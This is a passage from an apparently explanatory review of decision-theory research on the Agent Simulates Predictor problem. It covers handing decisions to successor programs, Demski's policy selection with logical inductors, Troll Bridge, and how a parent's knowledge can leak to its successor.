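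Dai made the same claim for two other Newcomb problems that he had posted in April 2010. One is a version of the limited predictor problem in which the predictor stops simulating the agent after 10^100 steps, while the agent has 10^200 steps available. For the hand-over to work, the steps that the parent takes before handing over and the steps that the successor takes to choose must total no more than 10^100.

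Dai's other problem penalises a habit of handing over to simpler programs. The agent picks one of a million boxes. The predictor has used 10^100 steps, with whatever shortcuts it could find, to predict the pick, and has put $1,000,000 in every box except the predicted one. The agent has 10^50 more steps than the predictor had, but no copy of the predictor's program. If it hands over to a simple, predictable successor, it gets nothing. If it picks in a way the predictor cannot foresee at all, it has about a one in a million chance of picking the empty box, so its expected winnings are about $999,999. Dai's own point was that the environment can respond to properties of a computation other than its output, including how predictable it is.

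When Dai republished the idea, he wrote that he was not very happy with it. In a comment on another post, he said he thought UDT2 did better than UDT1.1 on ASP but was less elegant than he had hoped. Slepnev listed ASP among the open problems of updateless theory, and thirteen years later a forum commenter still described it as open.

### How visible the hand-over must be

So far the predictor has been able to foresee or observe the hand-over. Suppose instead it notices only with probability *r*, and otherwise expects two-boxing. A one-boxing successor gets $1,000,000 if the predictor noticed and nothing if it did not, so handing over is worth *r* × $1,000,000. Keeping the decision is worth $1,000, so the parent should hand over if *r* is more than 0.1%.

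The threshold is this low because the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. In general, *r* must exceed the smaller sum divided by the larger. If the transparent box held $100,000, the predictor would have to notice more than 10% of the time, and if it held $500,000, more than half the time.

A predictor may also make the opposite mistake and credit the parent with a hand-over that never took place. If it does so with probability *m*, a parent that keeps the decision can expect *m* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, and the requirement becomes *r* − *m* > 0.001. A predictor that assumed every capable agent had handed over would give the parent no reason to do so. It has to be able to tell the two kinds of agent apart. (These calculations need nothing beyond the standard payoffs, but the forum posts do not make them.)

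Economists have studied a similar question about people who hire others to act for them, such as owners whose managers set a firm's prices and clients whose lawyers negotiate for them. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, write that the idea of using a binding public contract with a third party as a commitment dates back at least to Schelling (1960), the economist after whom Parfit named his robbery example. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a delegate with irreversible instructions to play a certain strategy as, in effect, a device that commits the player to that strategy.

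Hidden instructions commit a player to much less than public ones. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) argued that contracts outsiders cannot observe add no commitment if everyone knows that some contract would fully align the delegate with the principal, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. The Nash equilibrium outcomes, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone, are then the ones the principals would reach by playing the game themselves.

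Katz did not think these assumptions usually hold. When they fail, clauses that the principal adds only to motivate the delegate or share risk can also commit the delegate.

Koçkesen and Ok considered a case in which outsiders can see that there is a delegate but not the terms of the contract. In their example, player 1 makes player 2 a low or high offer. If player 2 accepts a low offer, player 1 gets $5 and player 2 gets $1. Accepting a high offer reverses these amounts. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Since $1 is better than nothing, player 2 will accept a low offer, so player 1 makes one.

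Player 2 can instead hire a delegate with a "tough" contract, which pays the delegate for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. If player 1 can read the contract, player 1 makes the high offer, and player 2 gains as long as the delegate costs less than $4 in total. If player 1 cannot read it, the outcome depends on how likely player 1 thinks a tough contract is. A delegate with a "weak" contract would accept any offer. Player 1 therefore gets $5 from a low offer if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, but gets $1 from a high offer either way. So player 1 makes the high offer if they think the probability of a tough contract is more than 4/5.

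Two kinds of equilibrium are possible in that situation. In one, player 2 hires nobody, because player 1 would take any delegate for a weak one. In the other, player 2 hires a delegate, usually a tough one, and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok find the equilibrium without a delegate unconvincing. Nobody would pay for a delegate who does what they would have done themselves, so player 1 should infer from the delegate's presence that the contract is tough.

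Could a predictor reason in the same way, filling the box whenever it sees a hand-over, even if it cannot read the successor? The payoffs of Newcomb's problem rule this out. In the bargaining game, player 2 gains nothing by secretly using a weak contract once player 1 has made a high offer, because tough and weak delegates both accept it. In Newcomb's problem, a parent that secretly installed a two-boxer would get $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than an honest parent gets. The predictor would soon be paying for hand-overs to two-boxers. Noticing the hand-over is therefore not enough, and the predictor must also be able to derive the successor's choice. (The comparison is not one that Koçkesen and Ok make.)

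Their result also assumes that player 2 and the delegate do not renegotiate after the game begins. Suppose player 1 makes a low offer anyway and the delegate is about to refuse it. Player 2 could offer to pay the delegate the same fee for accepting. The delegate would lose nothing and player 2 would be $1 better off. If player 1 expects them to do this, the tough contract won't deter a low offer. A parent that can reprogram its successor has the same weakness.

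### Whether the reward is fair

A two-boxer can grant that the parent profits from handing over the decision and still deny that this is evidence about which choice is rational. Almost any change to oneself can be profitable if someone offers a large enough reward for it. In one example from this debate, a superintelligence gives millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. Acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false. By the same reasoning, a reward for becoming a one-boxer does not make one-boxing rational.

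The objection does not count against handing over the decision early. A parent that follows causal decision theory and installs a one-boxer before the predictor makes its prediction is choosing the act with the best effects, by its own theory. It can still think the successor's choice is a mistake, and Parfit's distinction between a rational disposition and rational acts allows for this. The objection does apply to anyone who infers from the parent's willingness to pay to become a one-boxer that one-boxing is the right choice for an agent already facing the boxes.

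Some decision theorists try to set aside problems that reward an agent for something other than its choices. Chris Leong asked in the forum post *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* whether ASP is one of these problems. The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless theory, acknowledges that no algorithm can do well on every problem, since a problem could punish every agent that decides by any method other than taking the first option in alphabetical order. It argues that Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. Leong doubted that ASP passes this test, because the predictor can reliably predict the agent only if the agent's algorithm is below some level of complexity.

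Leong is right that the agent's method matters in ASP, but an agent doesn't have to be weak to get the million. A powerful program with a fixed rule to one-box gets it too, because the predictor can read the rule. In the alphabetical problem, by contrast, what an agent would choose on the merits makes no difference. One participant in the 2011 discussion thought ASP was the more reasonable problem because an agent that maximises utility might win it by finding a short enough argument for one-boxing, but could win the alphabetical problem only by suspending its maximising.

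Dai replied to Leong that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that ASP captures a difficulty in bargaining. He also saw no reason why a theory would have to do badly elsewhere to do well on ASP. Leong had the opposite intuition. Dai answered that if one theory handled problems like ASP and another handled the rest, an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faced and then use the appropriate theory. This procedure would itself be a decision theory that did well on both kinds. His argument shows that the agent faces no general trade-off, but the agent would have to recognise ASP before it simulated the predictor, which it could not do in the version with the encrypted rules.

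Another reply supported Leong. Its author had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless theory, using game trees, programs with halting oracles, and formulas in a logic of provability. The author had found that ASP did not translate into any of them, but had not managed to define a fair class for ordinary programs and left that question open.

A further reply treated ASP as one round in a long series. In each round, the agent and the predictor have enough computing power to know everything that happened in earlier rounds. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It learns from experience what the agent does, however the agent's source code is written. The problem is therefore fair in the sense that the agent's payoff depends only on its policy.

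The series also gives a causal parent a reason to hand over the decision after the prediction, which it lacks when it plays only once. If it installs a one-boxer while the predictor still expects two-boxing, it loses $1,000 in that round. But the predictor learns from this choice what to expect next time, and in each later round, one-boxing with a full box pays $999,000 more than two-boxing with an empty one.

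## Letting an earlier, less informed self choose the policy

Dai's UDT2 doesn't specify how long an agent should think before it first chooses what to become. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) fixes that time in advance. The agent thinks briefly, uses its beliefs at that point to choose a policy, and then thinks for much longer. The policy is a program that determines how the agent acts on what it learns afterward. When Paul Christiano asked how this differed from UDT2, Demski answered that one can define policy selection precisely, which nobody had done for UDT2. He did not expect it to solve any problem that UDT2 would fail.

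Policy selection reverses the order of a hand-over, in which a strong parent leaves a weak program in charge. The agent's early, weak stage chooses a policy that its later, stronger stage must follow. The agent keeps all its computing power and gives up only some control over what it does with the results.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* compares a weak stage directing a strong one to a limited agent designing a more powerful agent to do its bidding. The limited agent starts out in control because it does the designing, but it may find it hard to stay in control. An agent that is updateless only about its observations has an easier task, since it can write down in advance what to do after each one. An agent that is also updateless about its later computations can't do this for everything it might compute, so it has to trust a program whose reasoning it cannot yet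 follow.

### Beliefs as market prices

Demski's agent gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe as a kind of stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders, which are fairly fast programs, buy and sell these shares while a slow theorem-prover runs alongside the market. The prices count as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

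Nobody can calculate the 10^100th digit of π in a reasonable time. But if the market priced shares in many statements like "that digit is a 7" at 60 cents each, a trader could profit by selling them all, because only about one in ten would pay out. The price therefore settles near 10 cents. In the same way, the market can learn from similar cases that a predictor is usually right, long before it can repeat the predictor's calculation.

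The market also prices statements about its own later prices. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a logical inductor does not expect its later beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction, and it trusts its own reasoning as a whole. So the agent has good reason, early on, to choose a program that relies on its later beliefs. If it chooses a program that ignores them in ASP, it does so because the predictor responds to how the agent uses them, not because they are likely to be false.

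### The algorithm

A logical inductor only supplies beliefs, so Demski had to add a rule for making decisions. Let P*ₙ* be the market's prices after *n* steps, where *n* is as long as the agent will run. Let *f*(*n*) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of *n*. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the logical inductor to step *f*(*n*).
2. For each policy on a list, it uses the prices at that step to estimate what it would get if it adopted the policy.
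3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally explores by picking one at random.
4. It runs the logical inductor on to step *n* and gives the prices P*ₙ* to the policy, which outputs an action.

If we write *m* for *f*(*n*), the estimate for a policy *p* is

E*ₘ*(U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m*, policy(*x*) = *p*).

U(*x*) is the payoff to an agent that runs to step *x*. The formula uses *x* instead of *n* because *n* may be so large that the early market does not yet trade in any statement that mentions it, so the market considers an unspecified problem in which the policy choice falls at step *m*. The rest is an ordinary conditional expectation, so this is the evidential rule from Newcomb's problem, applied to policies and early beliefs instead of acts and late beliefs.

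The list of policies has to grow with *n*, or the best policy might never get onto it, but it has to grow slowly. If the market has only rough estimates for a very long list, the top policy is likely to be overrated. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can bet that the policies near the top are overrated and profit until their prices fall. Demski did not work out the right speed, but he thought one probably exists.

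The agent explores so that the market can learn about policies the agent would otherwise never try. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that acting at random can change how predictable an action is, so ordinary exploration works badly against a predictor. Suppose an agent in ASP usually takes both boxes but one-boxes on rare random occasions. The predictor does not predict these occasions, so the opaque box is empty each time, and the agent learns that one-boxing earns nothing.

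*Predictable Exploration*, the post in which the two-stage idea first appeared, avoids this problem by having the agent explore at the early stage. The market at step *f*(*n*) cannot predict the random choice, but a predictor that runs for longer can. When the agent happens to explore a one-boxing policy, the predictor sees this and fills the box. The market then learns what an agent gets when others can tell that it will one-box.

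### Agent simulates predictor with numbers

Suppose that the agent chooses its policy at step 100, the predictor stops at step 10,000, and the agent runs to step 1,000,000. (The numbers are only illustrative. Demski argued in general terms.)

At step 100, the agent has not run long enough to know the prediction. But the market may have learned that the predictor repeats the agent's first 100 steps to find out which policy the agent has adopted, then responds to that policy. If so, the market assigns a high probability to a full box conditional on a one-boxing policy and a low probability conditional on a two-boxing policy. The parent loses this difference between the two probabilities when it finishes its simulation.

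The predictor can foresee that a policy of waiting until step 1,000,000 and then doing whatever looks best would lead to two-boxing, so the agent adopts the one-boxing policy. The predictor repeats the choice and fills the box. At step 1,000,000 the agent knows that the box is full and that taking both would pay $1,001,000, but its policy doesn't use this knowledge, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

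In Demski's version, the predictor is also a logical inductor, so it assigns a probability *q* to one-boxing instead of looking for a proof. Demski considered two rules for filling the box. The predictor could put in an amount proportional to *q*, or the full million if *q* reaches some cutoff, such as 95%.

Under the proportional rule, the box contains $1,000,000*q*. If *q* is also the true probability that the agent one-boxes, the agent can expect

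$1,000,000*q* + $1,000(1 − *q*).

Each extra percentage point of one-boxing adds $10,000 to the box and costs the agent $10, so the best policy is to one-box every time.

If the predictor uses a cutoff, the agent does slightly better by sometimes taking both boxes. When it takes only one box just over 95% of the time, that box is still full, and the agent gets the other $1,000 almost one time in twenty, for an average of about $1,000,050.

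| How often the agent one-boxes | Box filled in proportion | Box filled above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $500 |
| 94% | $940,060 | $60 |
| 95.1% | $951,049 | $1,000,049 |
| Always | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The extra $50 is hardly worth pursuing. If the predictor's estimate falls just below the cutoff, the agent loses the million, so on these payoffs the mixed policy is better only if the chance of that is less than one in 20,000. A logical inductor's estimates become accurate in the long run, but they may not be that precise in a particular case. The agent also needs a source of randomness that the predictor cannot work out by step 10,000. Otherwise the predictor will leave the box empty exactly when the agent takes both, and the agent's average will drop to about $950,050.

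### Why stopping a proof search early is not enough

The same trick probably doesn't work for the proof-searching agents in orthonormal's 2015 posts, as a comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains. The predictor in the example searches for proofs in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The agent uses only PA but has much more time. If the agent were built to stop early, it could reason that there is a short proof of its one-boxing, that the predictor will find this proof, and that it will therefore get the million. It would then one-box, and its reasoning would be correct.

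It is hard to build an agent that stops early here but thinks for longer in problems where that helps. Such an agent must recognise that it should act now, while its act is still simple enough for the predictor to prove. But it must also have searched long enough to check that the predictor makes no false predictions in its limited time, because only then can it rule out getting the money from both boxes. According to the comment, it is very unlikely that any length of search satisfies both conditions, because of limits on what a proof system can establish about its own proofs.

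A logical inductor can learn to trust a predictor with stronger axioms, within limits, from how the predictor's predictions turn out, without having to prove that the predictor is sound. Demski remarks that the strength of an agent's axioms and its computing power, which have opposite effects in the proof-based version of ASP, become a single quantity for logical inductors. So there may well be a period when the market trusts the predictor but has not yet worked out what it predicted. The agent has to choose its policy in that period.

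### The choice of *f*

In the example, the period ends at around step 10,000. An agent that chose its policy at step 20,000 could already have repeated the predictor's whole calculation. Like a parent that has finished its simulation, it would then prefer two-boxing. The predictor would have stopped before the agent chose a policy, so it would have to rely on what it had learned about agents that choose so late.

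It is much harder to say when the period begins. Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their results for the long run and acknowledge that their bounds on how fast the beliefs improve are poor. They also show that a market remains a logical inductor if one changes its prices on any finite number of days, because a trader can win only a limited amount from a limited number of bad prices. So the prices for the first 100 steps could be nonsense, and the market would still meet the definition. The worked case assumed that by step 100 the market had learned how the predictor responds to policies, which the theory does not guarantee.

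The theory also does not help calculate a safe starting point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

Demski made this a central criticism in a follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). He wrote that logical induction, the best available theory of logical uncertainty, gives "essentially no guarantees" about beliefs at short times. An agent with poor early beliefs could protect itself by adopting a policy of thinking for longer and choosing later. But to recognize that it should do this, it needs early beliefs that are at least accurate about how bad they are. Demski wanted a set of early beliefs that already allowed for everything later computation might reveal, so that a policy chosen early would respond sensibly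 to it, but nobody had found one.

The agent's designer could respond by making *f* grow faster, so that the agent thinks longer before it chooses its policy. The choice would be better informed, but more predictors would finish before the agent makes it. If the agent chooses at step 100, a predictor that stopped at step 50 has already made its prediction, and the agent may know the result. A slower *f* lets the agent choose before more of these predictors finish, but gives it less time to think first. The figures of 100 and 1,000,000 fit an *f* that is the cube root of *n*. If *f* is instead the logarithm to base 2, an agent that runs for a million steps chooses its policy at about step 20. To think for 100 steps before choosing, it would have to run for 2^100 steps, or about 10^30.

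Demski described the same trade-off in counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor rewards the agent if it would have paid. An agent that has not seen the coin land does best with a policy of paying. In the logical version, the coin is a mathematical fact, such as a digit of π. If the market can compute the digit by step *f*(*n*), the agent knows which way the coin fell and has no reason to pay. With a slower *f*, the agent will pay even when the digit is fairly easy to compute, but it chooses its policy while the market still gives weight to many possibilities that a little more computation would rule out.

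Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like ASP at the start and decide what to do as soon as it detects one. Demski replied that a logical inductor's initial beliefs are not good enough to detect such problems or to decide how to handle them. He also thought that information does not divide neatly into facts to ignore and facts to use, and that an agent does better to ask how each fact should affect its action. In ASP, for example, the agent's choice should depend on what it knows about the rules but not on what it knows about the prediction.

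Overall, he judged policy selection to be "just a dirty trick". It solves more problems at once than any other such trick he knew of, but only if someone chooses *f* well, and it doesn't specify how to do that. His verdict seems fair for ASP. The agent gets the million because its designer made it choose when it understood the predictor but didn't know the prediction, and a designer who knew enough to do that could have just told it to one-box.

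A bad early choice can also do lasting damage, because the agent keeps following the policy however much it learns. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one participant argued that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of "trapped priors". These are initial beliefs that keep directing an agent's behaviour after experience should have corrected them.

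Choosing *f* is harder when the other agent has goals of its own. The predictor in ASP has none and only responds to the agent's policy. In the bargaining game, where a weak player can demand $9 of the $10, a player gains by committing to a demand first, provided the other player can work out what that demand is. Two policy-selecting players would therefore each want the smaller *f*, which Demski called a race to make the most uninformed decision. But each player also wants to understand how the other will respond to its policy. This is harder than choosing a single act, and the race gives each player a reason to spend less time on it.

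### What the agent sees from each stage

Policy selection is worth taking seriously despite these problems, partly because it gives an account of what it means for a prediction to depend on a choice. We ordinarily reason about Newcomb's problem from the outside, so we can put a one-boxer in front of the predictor, then a two-boxer, and compare the results. An agent inside the problem cannot do this, since it is only ever one kind of agent. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests that the agent can recover most of the outside view by going back to an early state of its own beliefs and asking what would follow from each policy.

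In the example, the prediction varies with the policy when viewed from step 100 but is a fixed fact when viewed from step 1,000,000. On Demski's account, these belong to a series of views for different amounts of processing power. Neither is the correct one, but some views in the series have most of the properties we would want. This partly answers the critic who compared the predictor to a rock. The critic's description fits what the agent knows at the end of its calculation, but the agent can choose its policy from an earlier point.

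### Adding earlier stages

Richard Ngo proposed a way to choose the policy more carefully. The agent could start with the market at step *f*(*f*(*n*)), rather than *f*(*n*), and use it to decide how to use the beliefs at *f*(*n*). It would then use those beliefs to decide how to use its final beliefs, at step *n*.

With the cube root as *f* and a run of 1,000,000 steps, the first of these decisions would come at about step 5. The agent would be safe even from a predictor that stopped at step 50, but it would be relying on a market that had run for five steps to choose how to use one that had run for a hundred. *Predictable Exploration* had already considered a chain of such stages and raised the question of how early a stage one can trust with any power, given "the madness of the early stages".

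Martín Soto replied to Ngo that extra stages can help in particular cases, and that he had tried some himself, but that they don't change the trade-off. Adding stages gives more protection against learning something too soon, but also gives more influence to a very early stage that makes silly decisions. He thought the general problem was unsolvable. To know exactly what information the agent should have when it chooses, one must either start with the right beliefs by luck or think about the matter at length, and so learn the things one wanted not to know yet.

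Demski also preferred another approach, finding a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore when choosing its policy. He thought an agent that ignores too much might give up control to beings we do not think exist, because it never ruled them out. One that takes too much into account might miss opportunities to cooperate with others who reason as it does. Soto agreed with him that which facts to ignore depends on the beliefs people start with and the problems that actually come up, so Soto did not expect a general theorem to settle the question.

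### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails the Troll Bridge problem whatever *f* is. The agent can stay for a payoff of 5 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 10. If it crosses while randomly exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Otherwise, crossing is safe. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing pays 0. It would then adopt a policy of staying, so it would cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if crossing provably pays 0, then it does pay 0. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement, so the agent proves that crossing pays 0 and stops crossing. A slower *f* only delays this, because as long as *f* keeps growing, the market at step *f*(*n*) will eventually find the proof.

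The agent avoids the harm in ASP by choosing before it has computed one particular fact, but the harmful conclusion in Troll Bridge is about the agent's own way of choosing, and any stage that reasons well enough will reach it. Demski's later post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a logical-inductor agent that may cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Once it finds the proof, it never chooses to cross again. This is more than caution, because in a version with ordinary probabilities the agent is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, and it stays away even if the explosion would do it almost no harm.

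Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth strongly favoured crossing. Demski answered that the trader would lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, if prices jump to 100% once the theorem-prover proves a statement, but he agreed that this needed a more thorough check. A follow-up, *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), concluded that this kind of logical inductor probably does eventually fail. It also found an unexpected loophole that appears to let the standard kind fail.

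An agent whose beliefs follow proofs less strictly may still cross the bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski allowed that such looseness can block the argument, but only "fortuitously". The looseness is a defect in the agent's beliefs, and if its designer repaired it, the agent would stop crossing.

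## How the parent's knowledge can reach the successor

Policy selection keeps the prediction from influencing the agent's choice by having the agent choose early. A parent that builds a separate successor may already have done a lot of thinking, and some of the results can end up in the successor's program. Leakage is any way that what the parent has computed about the prediction influences the successor. The forum posts treat leakage mostly as a problem for updateless agents and do not list the ways it can happen in a hand-over.

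A parent can leak the most knowledge to its successor when it hands over the decision before the predictor examines anything, because it may have already run the predictor's program on each candidate successor. Suppose it finds a candidate for which the predictor would fill the box, and adds a note saying so to that candidate's memory. On reading the note, the candidate becomes certain that the box contains the million, so it takes both boxes. But the predictor examines the program with the note included, finds that it will take both boxes, and leaves the box empty. The note is now false, and adding it has cost $999,000.

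### Conclusions left in memory

If the parent makes its successor by copying itself and lowering the limit on computing steps, the copy inherits the parent's files. The parent can easily delete a line that states the prediction, but unfinished work is harder to spot. If the predictor's program takes 10,000 steps and the parent has saved its state after 9,900 of them, a successor limited to 200 steps can run the last 100 and learn the prediction, even though it couldn't run the whole program. A proof or shortcut that the parent found along the way could also bring the prediction within the successor's reach.

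A parent that searches its memory for harmful items may miss some. It is safer to build the successor from a copy of the memory made before the parent began working on the predictor. This copy can contain a good deal of mathematics. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, makes a similar point about updateless agents: logical facts built in at the outset are harmless, but facts learned later cause trouble because the agent then stops caring about possibilities that its earlier self cared about. For a successor, the facts in the copy are harmless if it cannot derive the prediction from them in the steps it has.

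### Beliefs that already contain the answer

Deleting stored results doesn't reset the parent's probabilities. In a logical inductor, traders that bet correctly on the prediction have gained wealth, which gives them more influence over prices. A parent that deletes its stored results but passes on its market therefore passes on the prediction too. Benson-Tilsen describes traders as learning logical facts "behind the scenes". There is also no sensible way to get from the market what its prices would have been if a finished computation had come out the other way.

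The parent might try giving the successor fresh beliefs and withholding the facts it would need to work out the prediction. Research on universal inductors shows a weakness in this plan, because an inductor built without theorems can still gain them through conditioning. An ordinary logical inductor receives theorems from a theorem-prover running alongside the market. *Universal Inductors* defines a universal inductor, which receives no theorems and is, at each stage, a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. To make it reason about arithmetic, one matches positions in the string to arithmetical sentences and conditions on the theorems of PA. Conditioning on the theorems of ZFC instead gives a logical inductor for set theory. This works because, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove, a logical inductor conditioned on a suitable list of sentences is a logical inductor for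 the theory that includes them.

Scott Garrabrant tried to build an updateless agent this way. One part of the agent produces a list of logical facts. Before it receives any of them, the other part uses the universal inductor to choose a policy that specifies an action for every list the first part might produce. The agent then applies the policy to the actual list. Because it chooses the policy first, it seems to choose without knowing any of the facts.

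Garrabrant reported that the attempt fails. A powerful universal inductor's probabilities reflect the digits of π even if it was never given the axioms of arithmetic. It gives more weight to strings that a short program can print, and a short program can print π forever. A string that matches π for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer program, which must also specify where the departure comes. An arbitrary position among the first million digits takes about 20 bits to specify, so if each extra bit of program halves a string's weight, a string that departs from π there gets about a millionth of the weight of π itself. After a long run of the digits, the inductor therefore gives high probability to the true ones continuing. This makes the agent fail in counterfactual mugging, for example, where it is supposed to give weight to a world in which the digit is different.

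*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* gives the formal result behind this. In the limit, a logical inductor's beliefs predict at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error. A program that prints the digits of π is one such predictor. Since the constant limits the total error over all the digits, the inductor eventually gets them almost exactly right.

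Garrabrant concluded that a universal inductor models uncertainty about which theory is true, which he had mistaken for uncertainty about what computations output. An agent can know the result of a calculation without having the axioms of arithmetic.

These results concern inductors that have run for a long time. Benson-Tilsen gives a universal inductor just enough of PA to define π and asks for the 10^100th binary digit of π. After ten steps, the inductor can at best give each value a probability of about 50%, but after 10^100 steps it gives the right value a probability close to 1, without having received any new axioms. So a strict limit on computing steps is a better way to keep the successor ignorant than withholding facts.

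A successor that runs only briefly can still learn from the predictor's record. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor can learn that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, even if no general proof of this exists. A predictor that has left every box empty for a certain kind of agent has an equally regular record. But the parent can't just withhold the record, because the successor also needs it to learn that the prediction correlates with the choice.

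#### Whether one can remove a belief

Another forum contributor later doubted that anyone could remove a known digit from a universal inductor. Its traders include every reasonably fast way of calculating the digit. Some use well-known algorithms, and others use algorithms nobody has invented yet. Some work in encrypted form or estimate the digit by random sampling. One might check its own work continually and return an error if somebody alters it. To replace the digit with a false one, someone would have to tamper with all of these traders, then with everything connected to them, until the falsehood extended to all of mathematics.

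One could tamper only with the most obvious calculations, but the outcome would then depend on how the traders are written. A predictor that used this method might reward one inductor and not another, even though both would behave the same way in reality. The contributor thought such a problem unfair, since it rewards an agent for how it thinks instead of what it does. A parent trying to edit the prediction out of its own beliefs has the same difficulty, because it may not recognise all the places where the answer is stored.

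A commenter objected that the argument used an inductor in the limit. If a digit is too hard to compute in the time available, no trader can predict it, so there is nothing to remove. The objection seems right, and it is another reason to limit the successor's steps rather than edit its beliefs.

#### Beliefs that stay ignorant

Benson-Tilsen calls the missing remedy a thin prior, a set of beliefs that an agent could calculate more and more precisely without absorbing new logical facts. It would have to describe the consequences of different policies, and the agent would still have to be able to use the results of its computations. A successor in ASP needs much the same combination of ignorance and understanding. In ordinary probability theory, the standard choice of beliefs that add nothing to the information given is the maximum entropy distribution, but logical uncertainty has no accepted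 counterpart. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* mentions thin priors as one way to think of the early beliefs that policy selection lacks.

A more limited remedy exists if the designer can name the dangerous fact in advance. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a report on a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent that gives weight both to Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of π is even" and to Peano arithmetic plus the opposite claim. One of these theories is inconsistent, but the agent uses both. In each theory, it samples random proofs, discards the invalid ones, and uses the rest to estimate the value of each option. It then averages the estimates over the theories. The agent stays uncertain about the digit no matter how fast it can calculate. If offered a simple bet on the digit, it can still choose to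 run a program that works out the answer.

For ASP, one might give equal weight to a theory in which the predictor expects one-boxing and a theory in which it expects two-boxing. But this would not be enough. Each theory fixes the contents of the box, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both. If the payoff proofs are about equally easy to find, the agent values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, and takes both boxes. It is ignorant of the prediction but has lost the connection between the prediction and its choice. (The workshop notes do not discuss this case.)

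### What the choice of design reveals

Even if a parent gives its successor clean memory and fresh beliefs, it can still convey the prediction through its choice of which successor to build. The forum posts do not analyse this route, but a little notation makes it clear.

Let *s* be the prediction the parent has computed, with *s* = 1 if the predictor expects one-boxing and *s* = 0 if it expects two-boxing. Let D(*s*) be the successor the parent then builds. If D(1) and D(0) are different programs, a successor that can read its own code and knows how the parent chose can work out *s* without simulating anything, by checking which of the two programs it is.

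For example, suppose the parent includes a module for investing a million dollars if it finds the box full, and leaves the module out otherwise. The two designs are otherwise identical, and either would one-box if it knew nothing about *s*.

| | What the successor infers | What it takes | Was the prediction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1, so the parent includes the module | The box is full | Both boxes | No |
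| *s* = 0, so the parent leaves it out | The box is empty | Both boxes | Yes |

Only a prediction of two-boxing comes true, so an accurate predictor leaves the box empty and the successor gets $1,000. The choice between two designs conveys at most one bit of information, which is enough to reveal the prediction. Had the parent included the module in both cases, the successor would have learned nothing from it and taken one box. The predictor could have worked this out and filled the box.

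If the parent fixes the design before it computes *s*, then D(1) = D(0), and the parent's knowledge cannot reach the successor by this route. The same holds if the parent has already computed *s* but builds the same program either way, provided the successor is sure that the parent did so. The design here includes everything the successor can observe about itself, such as its data and the time at which it started. A parent that hands over immediately when the box is full but after a delay when it is empty therefore reveals the prediction.

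#### How strong the hint must be

The design may only hint at the prediction. Suppose the successor thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let *L* be how many times likelier its design is when the box is full than when it is empty. By Bayes' theorem, its probabilities of a full box are

*a* = 0.99*L* / (0.99*L* + 0.01) if it one-boxes, and

*b* = 0.01*L* / (0.01*L* + 0.99) if it two-boxes.

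This assumes that the design depends on the prediction but is otherwise unconnected to the successor's choice. As before, the successor one-boxes if *a* − *b* is more than 0.001.

| *L* | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hint) | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.980 | One box |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.916 | One box |
| 1,000 | 0.99999 | 0.910 | 0.090 | One box |
| 100,000 | 0.9999999 | 0.99901 | 0.00099 | Both boxes |

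The successor keeps taking one box until *L* reaches about 99,000, so a weak hint doesn't change its choice. If the choice between two designs would reveal whether the box is full, the parent could still keep the successor taking one box by swapping the designs at random once in 50,000 times, provided the successor knew about the swaps. A less accurate predictor lowers the threshold. If the predictor is right only 60% of the time, the successor takes both boxes once its design is about 830 times more likely with a full box than with an empty one.

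#### Passing a test

A parent that tests candidates on the predictor's program can accidentally give them a nearly perfect hint. If it installs only a candidate for which the predictor would fill the box, then any candidate that knows about the test can reason that it would not be running unless it had passed. It concludes that the box is full and takes both. The predictor can foresee this reasoning, so the candidate fails the test. The candidates that pass either do not know about the test or do not act on what they could infer from passing it.

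### Inferring the prediction from one's own existence

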